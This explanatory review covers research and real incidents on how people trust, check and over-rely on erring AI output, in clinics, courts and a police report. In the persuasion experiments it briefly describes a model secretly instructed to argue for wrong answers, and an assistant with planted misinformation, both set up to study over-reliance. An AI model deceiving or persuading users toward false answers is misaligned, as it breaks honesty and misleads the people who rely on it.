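*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to track trust over time. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, so they could not know or look up the answers. A simulated AI system answered each question and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement and then learned the result. Confidence was normally a useful cue, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. But after ten normal questions, one group received five wrong answers, each with a confidence of 70% or more.

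That group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They were also worse at telling when the system was right (78% against 89%). Five right answers shown with very low confidence reduced bets too, but by less. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
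|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The fall in bets after a single error could be due to chance. Beyond about five errors, bets fell no further, but people's earnings after the errors kept shrinking, from 158 cents with five errors to 118 with nine. After five errors, people's judgement of the system had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not.

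A bet is an imperfect measure of trust, because participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. A low bet therefore means that someone doubts their own judgment of the system, not that they reject its answer. The game took about seven minutes, so it can't show how trust recovers over weeks. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken people's reaction to errors.

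Distrust spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors occurred only in maths questions or only in trivia, bets on the affected subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. A doctor who catches a wrong dose may likewise become warier of letters written by the same system, whether or not they are accurate.

In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions about which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students adopted its answer.

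| Student's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Adopted the model's answer after it had been right four times | Adopted it after it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much less on a model with a bad record. Students without feedback relied on it about as much as on a model with a perfect record (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In the third experiment, on the earlier questions where they disagreed with the model, the students without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But rejecting an answer did not make them trust the model less the next time, perhaps because nothing confirmed that they had been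 right to reject it.

A system's good record also led people into error. After four correct answers with feedback, 67% of students gave up a right answer they had been about 95% sure of. If a summarising tool has been right for months, users may be least likely to question its first serious error.

The 61% figure overstates the model's influence. The researchers estimate that these students were so unsure that about 40% would have switched by chance. The model was also instructed to persuade them, which makes this a harsher test than an ordinary hallucination.

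In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants, and gave everyone feedback. When the advisor was right on half of the earlier questions, adoption of the model's answer fell from 74% on the first question to 55% on the last, while adoption of the human's answer fell from 50% to 45%. The steeper fall for the model resembles algorithm aversion, but adoption of its answers started so much higher that people still followed it at least as often as they followed a person. Part of that lead may come from better arguments, since the model's messages were about four times as long.

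Neither research group varied when the same errors appeared in a session, so it is unclear whether an early mistake does more lasting damage to trust than a late one.

### Apologies and corrections

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that repeated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew itself, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 in both other groups.

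Sen and Lee's study can show that people find a chatbot more credible when it corrects itself than when someone else corrects it. It can't show that self-correction preserves credibility, as they conclude, because nobody rated the chatbot, Drew, before the error and no group went without a correction. The published statistics also imply that the analysis covered 102 of the 120 participants. Participants' comments suggest why the source of the correction mattered. Several took self-correction as a sign of honesty, while one person in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly only to hide a wish to lie.

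*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports a similar limit to outside correction for human advisors. Errors damaged trust in the advisor, and the damage did not differ significantly whether an AI assistant intervened proactively, reactively or not at all.

Research on robots is more extensive, and it gives little reason to expect much from an apology. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review with mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, noting that none of them restored trust to its earlier level in experiments with repeated failures. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as errors accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that offered a simpler repair. Sen and Lee cite a more successful approach, in which trust rose above its starting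 level when a robot's behaviour showed that it had improved. This seems sensible, because an apology is not evidence that the next answer will be right.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had 162 people compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from language models for factual errors, fabrications and biased answers. They measured which apologies people preferred, but not whether people followed the model's next answer, which preference may not predict. Sen and Lee tested whether people accepted the correction itself, but not whether they followed later answers.

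Restoring trust in a decision-support system is useful only if its output is reliable enough to justify that trust. If a model corrects one in five of its own errors, users who see those corrections may check less carefully for the rest.

### How users describe their own trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a winter 2024–25 survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Most questions were open-ended. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

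The 49% who reported no change in trust may include people who had never knowingly met a hallucination, since 18% of users said they had never met one and another 14% were unsure. Among users who had knowingly met one, the share reporting no change could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter (if everyone in those two groups reported no change) to almost three-quarters (if none of them did). Unchanged trust could also be low trust, as with a respondent who had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and only six people expressed unrestricted trust.

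Ryser and colleagues did not compare the groups statistically, so any explanation of how they differed has to come from participants' comments. Prior awareness of hallucinations seems to have mattered a great deal. Some people first learned of them from an example in the survey and lost trust immediately. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop. Others already knew about the problem and described a gradual loss of trust. The 31% therefore includes an effect of the survey as well as of everyday errors.

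Trust also varied with what people used the model for. One respondent reported trusting the output 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. An answer doesn't become more accurate when less depends on it, so these figures make more sense as a description of the respondent's decision threshold. Someone who thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right can reasonably use it to choose a restaurant but refuse to use it to set a dose, because setting a dose requires more certainty.

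Of the respondents, 38% said they always verified output, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said they never did. Some of those who said they always checked also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. This exception is unfortunate for decision support but understandable, because checking a summary properly means reading the document it was supposed to save them from reading.

### Advice under an organisation's name

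Many people use a language model through an airline's service assistant or a hospital's information tool, and may assume that the organisation vouches for its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to how users of such systems handle errors. It distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Sceptical users can still fail to check an answer, or can miss the error when they do.

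Users can become sceptical when something in the answer looks wrong, such as a contradiction or a conflict with what they know, or when the answer contains a type of content they know is risky, such as figures, policy terms or citations. The evidence that risky content prompts scepticism is limited, since none of the studies compared it with safer content in the same experiment. Without a trigger, people seldom question the truth of what they hear in a cooperative conversation. They seem more willing to verify an answer when checking takes little effort, for instance when the answer cites its sources.

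Researchers don't yet know whether the organisation's name changes any of this. Blanchard and colleagues found little research on branded advisors and expect the effect to vary. A hospital's logo might lead people to think a doctor has vetted the answers, and advertising a tool as reliable could undo the scepticism a disclaimer is meant to create. An error can also damage the organisation's reputation, as when a police force lost public confidence. To measure the name's effect, researchers would have to show people the same wrong answer with and without the name and record whether they check it.

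### Professionals and the public

Kim, Jeong and colleagues surveyed 75 professionals in late 2024 for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. The largest group was 29 medical researchers, and only 23 respondents were physicians, although the paper presents the survey as one of clinicians. Forty used AI tools daily. Thirty reported high trust in the output, 25 moderate and 12 low.

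Thirty-seven people had encountered hallucinations, most often in literature reviews but also in diagnosis and treatment recommendations. When asked how they responded, 51 people (85%) said they cross-checked with other sources, and 11 said they stopped using the tool. Because only 37 had encountered a hallucination, at least 14 of the 51 were presumably describing what they would do if they encountered one.

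Fifty of 59 respondents thought the hallucinations they had seen might affect patients' health, yet only seven rated the impact on their own work as high or very high. The two answers are compatible because people can rate only the hallucinations they catch, and those are just a nuisance. Surveys of this kind leave out the hallucinations people miss, so they probably underestimate how often people meet false output.

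Larger polls suggest that people check AI output much less. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on output without verifying its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In EY's AI Sentiment Index for 2025, fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI produced, and in Germany 27% did.

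Much of the disagreement between these surveys may come from how the questions were worded. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 62% of respondents skipped the check at least some of the time, close to the 66% in the KPMG study. But 89% said they checked always or sometimes, which makes them sound far more careful than the employees in the KPMG study. A question about "regularly" verifying is stricter than one that allows "it depends". Kim and colleagues asked what people did after they had met a hallucination, when almost anyone would check. All of these figures predate the models of 2026.

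### Why people follow output they say they distrust

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used AI heavily despite complaining about its hallucinations and weak mathematics. They consulted human experts less than AI, although they trusted the experts more. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, people followed most wrong answers, even though few users in surveys say their trust is unrestricted.

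People follow systems they say they distrust partly because general distrust doesn't help them identify which answers to reject. Like the doctors discussed earlier, people who can't tell which answers are wrong will still make fewer mistakes by following a system that is right more often than they are. They can therefore call the system unreliable and follow it every time without contradicting themselves.

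The pooled data from Jones and colleagues fit this account. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, they were about as likely to adopt a false answer from the model as a true one. At 90% confidence, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to adopt a true answer than a false one. People could therefore tell good output from bad mainly when they were already confident and needed that ability least. Oliveira and colleagues saw something similar among people who evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and they accepted well-written errors as credible.

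Difficulty telling good answers from bad does not fully explain why people keep following a model after it errs. After four errors out of four, with feedback, students had reason enough to ignore the model without judging each answer. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average but still adopted its last answer 61% of the time. However, they gave the rating after the last question, and a group average cannot show whether the students who distrusted the model were the ones who followed it.

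Checking also takes time. One student said in an interview, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe logs from 77 people who used an assistant with misinformation planted in its responses. One habit of those who over-relied most was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it.

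Yet in Shaw and Nave's study, people given only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit. The puzzles had no source to look up, so the limit could not have kept people from checking one. Lack of time is probably a better explanation for the specialist, who would have to open another system or telephone the practice, than for someone solving a puzzle.

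Many of the apparent contradictions in surveys arise because people's trust in AI depends on the task. A person can distrust AI for medical questions and still rely on it for holiday plans without being inconsistent. Trusting AI only with some tasks protects people only if they recognise which tasks are risky. A doctor who would never ask a model to choose a dose may let it copy one into a referral summary, because the summary looks like paperwork.

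Finally, a question about trust may not measure what guides people's behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews research suggesting that trust can be a general disposition, a response to a situation or something learned from experience. A survey question about "AI" may mostly capture the general disposition. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where nobody received feedback, students noticed that the unhelpful model was wrong more often than the helpful one. They rated the frequency of its errors at 4.0 out of 7, against 3.0 for the helpful model, but then adopted its final answer just as often.

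An experiment by Spearing and colleagues, described in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, provides more direct evidence because it changed people's trust. A message discrediting AI as a source lowered participants' general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning. If a hospital surveys its doctors every year about their trust in the summarising tool, a drop in the score could mean that they have read about hallucinations. The hospital would have to look at what doctors do with the summaries to find out whether they would still pass on a wrong dose.

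## Records of systems in daily use

Clinics and courts keep records of what people do with model output at work. These records cover decisions about real patients and clients, made with systems that err at their ordinary rate rather than one set by a researcher. Unlike experiments, the records rarely include a count of every use or a known right answer for each decision.

### A model that checks clinicians in Kenya

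Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background of the electronic record. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the clinician has entered, then shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning, but they don't have to change their plan.

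*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table starts in March 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to it. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

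| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22 to 41) | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 57% | 49% |

The panel found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the model's last verdict on treatment was green, and no treatment error in 32% of those where it was red. The tool could still lower the total number of errors because the clinicians made many themselves and its warnings tended to fall on the worse plans. It may also have helped that clinicians wrote their own plan first, since a wrong warning then did direct harm only if it persuaded them to change a sound plan.

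At first, clinicians ignored or never saw many of the warnings. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the tool ran in the background without showing its warnings. The share fell to 20% after Penda coached its staff, showed them how they compared with colleagues and fixed delays in the software. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, so much of the benefit seems to have depended on how Penda introduced the tool. However, coaching people to clear red warnings also encourages them to follow incorrect ones.

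The panel judged only what clinicians wrote, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping, especially for history-taking. The doctors on the panel also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Pairs of doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it probably didn't create this one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

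*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two Nigerian clinics, relies less on the notes. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinic assessed the plans without knowing which came before the feedback and which came after, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

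### Harm at Penda and the later trial

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study. Reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In six cases, its warnings might have prevented harm if clinicians had seen and followed them. These cases were split evenly between clinicians with and without the tool, and each group had one death. One of the patients who died was an infant with low oxygen levels, for whom the tool had recommended oxygen at a time when red warnings did not display reliably.

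These reports are weak evidence that the advice was harmless. The panel found treatment errors in about half of the visits it rated, yet staff filed only 12 reports in about 40,000 visits. Staff can file a report only if someone notices a problem and connects it with the visit. If a patient received an unnecessary drug on the model's advice and recovered anyway, probably nobody would have reported it.

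In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to open themselves. Physicians found hallucinations in 3.4% of the model's responses. In some, the model misread abbreviations, for example expanding "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of responses, so most of the potentially harmful responses contained no hallucination. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm.

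Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, at least in part, in 67 of 115 cases (58%). The model's advice removed or reduced an existing risk in 118 cases, or 22% of those in which it gave beneficial advice, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The tool therefore did more good than harm, but clinicians seem to have been much more likely to accept its bad advice than its good advice.

That contrast is probably too stark. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that in many of them the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "adopts" such advice by keeping the existing plan, whereas adopting good advice usually means changing it. An endorsement can still do harm by discouraging second thoughts, but the 58% is not the share of sound plans that bad advice spoiled. The study also had no comparison group working without the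 tool.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the newer version. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and followed each patient for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included a missed diagnosis, emergency care and a return visit for unresolved symptoms. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the range around that estimate ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool.

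The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, in line with the 2025 study. It may have found no clear effect on patients because about 98% avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, and it had too few patients to detect anything smaller than a halving of the failure rate. Many errors in primary care also do not affect the patient's outcome, and some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old whose fast heart rate prompted a yellow alert. The clinician listened again, heard a murmur and referred the child, who had a congenital heart defect. She said that without the alert, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home.

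A panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Under-reliance was therefore more common than over-reliance at Penda, unlike in the Qazi trial, where researchers had planted errors in half of the cases. Together, the Penda studies are the best evidence that a fallible model can reduce total errors in real care, but they haven't yet shown that patients end up healthier.

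### Tools that write the note

AI Consult comments on a note the clinician has written, whereas an ambient scribe writes the note itself. The clinician can check the scribe's note only against memory unless someone keeps the recording.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 such systems. Supply Ontario, its purchasing agency, had sent every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with the recordings. This was a test before purchase, not a record of daily use, but the evaluators knew what the speakers had said. Two notes from each of 20 systems make 40 notes, which allows a rough conversion from systems to notes:

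| Error | Systems, out of 20 | Notes, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 | 9 to 18 |
| Wrong drug | 12 | 12 to 24 |
| Missing details about mental health | 17 | about 23 |

All 20 systems had won approval, but accuracy counted for 4% of the score and a presence in Ontario for 30%, and a system could pass with a zero for accuracy. Vendors also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run the recordings several times and sent in the best result. The error rate in a clinic could therefore be higher than in the table. It could also be lower, because the test used only two recordings and both involved mental health, which the systems handled badly.

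Some of these errors matter more than others. An invented order for blood tests mostly leads to an unnecessary test. A note that says "no masses found" when nobody mentioned any may stop the next doctor from looking, and a wrong drug in the record can carry over into the next prescription, like the wrong methotrexate dose. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples from a Dutch-speaking clinic. Its scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", which any reader would catch. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which looks like a normal entry in a medical record, in the note of a heart patient who had described a history of cancer.

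Stephen Crawford, Ontario's minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had come up in testing (CP24, 2026). The reply depends on doctors reading the notes closely. They had official guidance to do so, but the auditor found that the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

Hardly any studies have measured how often doctors correct an AI scribe's errors. *From authoring to editing* notes that studies of scribes in use focus on time saved and workload, and that error rates come largely from validation studies. Studies in clinics that do assess errors often rely on the judgment of the doctors who used the notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them for invented content, omissions and other errors. In *Ambient AI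 Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random sample of their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent.

*Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of around 1% to 3%, but warns that they depend on what each study counts. Doctors' ratings of their own notes, like the surveys described earlier, leave out the errors that doctors miss. Some vendors report the share of text that doctors edit, but this doesn't measure those errors either, because a doctor may rewrite half a note for style and leave the wrong drug in.

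To find out how often doctors correct errors, a hospital would need to keep the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. Someone who had not written the note could list the errors in the draft and count how many were gone from the signed note. Patients would have to agree to the hospital keeping the recordings.

There is even less evidence on social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about tools that transcribe and summarise their conversations. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that many had saved time, but that they disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, warns of serious consequences if staff don't review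 the output properly. Interviews can reveal such disagreements, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because a social worker who rates a tool as more accurate than a colleague does may have a better tool or may check its output less.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have the opposite problem from clinics: false citations are easy to confirm, but nobody has a count of all the documents that people wrote with a model's help. Doctors can disagree about the right treatment, whereas anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited judgment exists.

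Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, mostly invented citations. Vaquill, a software vendor, counted 2,184 cases in it as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Earlier totals are in Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the note *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

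| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has kept growing, but at a roughly steady pace through 2026. That pace is uncertain because Charlotin may add a decision months after a court issues it.

In Britain, most of the errors come from people who represent themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). These people may make more errors because they have less training and often no legal database. Their errors may also be easier to catch, because an employer's lawyers are likely to look up the cases cited against their client. If both sides represent themselves, the judge may be the only person who can spot an error, and some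 judges have issued orders that relied on invented cases.

Professionals make the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a case in which the High Court in London gave judgment on 29 October 2026. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) was prosecuting a 14-year-old boy over an offence he allegedly committed at 11, and his lawyers had asked it to reconsider. In April, a senior crown prosecutor decided to continue. Her written reasons referred three times to a judgment called *R v J*, which does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

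The CPS disclosed the reasons on 7 October to the boy's lawyers, who discovered that the cited case was invented. According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, the prosecutor said she had meant a real judgment from 15 years earlier. The two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not change the outcome. The Guardian, which reported the case on 3 November, understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may have seen the answer without deciding to use a model, like the participants in the film experiment who saw an AI answer automatically.

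The CPS says that it does not use AI to make legal decisions and that a person must check any output. In this case, a second, more senior lawyer approved the decision, yet the invented judgment stayed in the file for more than five months. It came to light because the boy's lawyers challenged the prosecution in court and obtained the written reasons. If nobody challenges a prosecution, the defence may never read the reasons for it. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) had reported in July that, in a separate incident, CPS lawyers cited two invented cases in written submissions to the High Court.

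### Why the count gives no rate

The number of cases in a database like Charlotin's depends on three quantities:

> cases recorded = documents filed × share with an invented citation × share of those that someone catches and records

Only the number of recorded cases is known. A thousand recorded cases could mean that courts received 2,000 documents with hallucinated content and caught half, or that they received 100,000 and caught 1%. Charlotin says in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations.

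A rising count doesn't prove that the problem is growing, either. Suppose lawyers start checking their opponents' citations routinely, and the share of invented citations that get caught doubles. Even if the number of bad filings fell by a quarter, the count would rise by half. The count could also fall because judges had grown tired of writing about the problem.

Counts of British cases differ because they include different kinds of cases. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that in November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases from 2026 in the published judgments of England and Wales. Both counts are incomplete because many lower courts do not publish their decisions.

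The Bureau also counts cases that do not involve invented citations. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. Looking up citations would not have exposed this, because the officer had asked Copilot to reframe the interviews.

A court could estimate the true rate of invented citations by looking up every case cited in a random sample of filings. If one filing in 500 contained an invented case, a sample of 5,000 would include about ten such filings. The court could then check how many of those ten the judge or the other side had already noticed.

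## Official decisions in which model errors were traced

A count of invented citations shows that errors reach official documents, but not whether they change decisions. An inquiry into a single decision can come closer to showing that, because investigators can obtain the drafts, emails and recordings and put them in order. In the best-documented British case, the order of events contradicts the best-known account.

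### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Such groups, which include the council and the police, advise on safety at sports grounds. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax.

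The force later told the group in a written report that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. The then chief inspector of constabulary described the source of the error in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). An interviewee told inspectors that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

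The police wrote the report containing the invented match for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the decision to ban Maccabi fans. Yet many accounts describe the match as a reason for the ban. Even the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, wrote in August 2026 that the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans".

| October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
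| 1 | West Midlands officers discuss the Amsterdam match with Dutch police by video. |
| 7 | Police brief the advisory group in person. Cooke found this briefing largely accurate. |
| 9 | The group's chair asks the police for a clearer rationale. |
| 10 | The police commander replies with a letter that contains false claims about Amsterdam. |
| 16 | Police brief the group again, without repeating those claims, and the group decides on the ban. |
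| 24 | The group reconsiders, using a written report that repeats the false claims and adds others, including the invented match. |

The police may have come across the invented match earlier. At a hearing recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara suggested that the search result had gone to an internal police meeting "very early on", when the force still expected to host the fans. If so, the commanders may have believed the match had taken place when they recommended the ban. But it would have been a poor reason for a ban, because the sentence that Cooke quotes mentions no disorder, and a recent visit without trouble would be an argument for letting the fans come.

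### The false claims about Amsterdam

The claims about Amsterdam bore directly on how dangerous the fans were. British MPs on the Home Affairs Committee reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that, according to confidential evidence, some of the key claims also came from a Copilot query. They did not identify which ones, but they concluded that some material in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. Model output therefore probably reached the group's chair six days before the ban.

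Besides the match, Cooke listed seven inaccuracies in the report of 24 October:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers. | Dutch commanders said 1,200. |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces. | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact. |
| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities. | Some fans targeted individuals, but not the areas where most Muslims live. |
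| These fans tore down Palestinian flags. | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down. Official reports record three incidents involving flags. |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | An official report mentions one assault on one driver. |
| They threw members of the public into the river. | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal. |
| Several police officers were injured. | One officer lost some hearing. |

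Copilot was not responsible for all of these. Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke that it might have come from their mentioning 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. Some of the other claims exaggerate real events, which either a person or a model could have done.

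All seven errors made the Amsterdam disorder look worse. If each error had been equally likely to make it look better or worse, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 128. That figure is only illustrative, because Cooke did not list every error and several may have come from the same source. The pattern fits Cooke's conclusion that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, influenced the police assessment. On this account, the police already held a belief and were slow to doubt output that agreed with it.

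### Who could have caught the errors

Whoever ran the search had the first chance to catch the invented match. Police told MPs that they had searched a national football system and found no record of Maccabi in Britain. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, suggested that this was the answer the police needed, because it meant there had been no recorded incidents. But someone kept searching until a tool supplied a match. People in the film experiment similarly replaced "I don't know" with whatever the AI told them.

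The force also had specialists who could have checked the report. Cooke found that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it and that some of its contents had never passed through the intelligence unit. Guildford acknowledged that the force had not asked the Dutch police whether the figure of 5,000 was right. The advisory group could have compared the claims with public accounts of the disorder, but the MPs found that it did not challenge the police enough. In November, a month after the ban, *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the report, and they did not recognise parts of it.

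By then, the claims had spread and, like the copied methotrexate dose, had become harder to correct. One officer told inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report. Senior officers also repeated some of the false claims to Parliament.

Nobody had marked which text came from the model, so senior officers could not tell which sentences needed extra checking. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs that the invented match came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January 2026, Guildford said "We do not use AI" and attributed the mistake to Google. A written correction followed on 12 January. The MPs concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled them, since the use of Copilot was unauthorised and nobody had told the chief constable about it before the second hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and the MPs criticised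 Guildford for not finding out.

### Whether the ban would have gone ahead anyway

The police changed their minds about hosting the fans after the call with the Dutch on 1 October. Nobody can establish exactly what the Dutch said, because the police did not record the call and the officer who took notes threw them away. According to minutes that Kohler read out, by 7 October the police already preferred a ban, "in the absence of intelligence". The false claims in the letter came three days later, so they cannot have caused that preference.

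The false claims may still have helped the proposal survive. The chair asked for a clearer rationale because the proposal had faced some challenge, and the letter answered that request. Although the police did not repeat the claims on 16 October, Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation. In Cooke's view, the recommendation was so emphatic that the group had little choice but to accept it.

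Apart from the false claims, the police had intelligence from September that some local people planned to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans. This real danger might have justified restrictions, though the police could also have escorted the fans to and from the ground.

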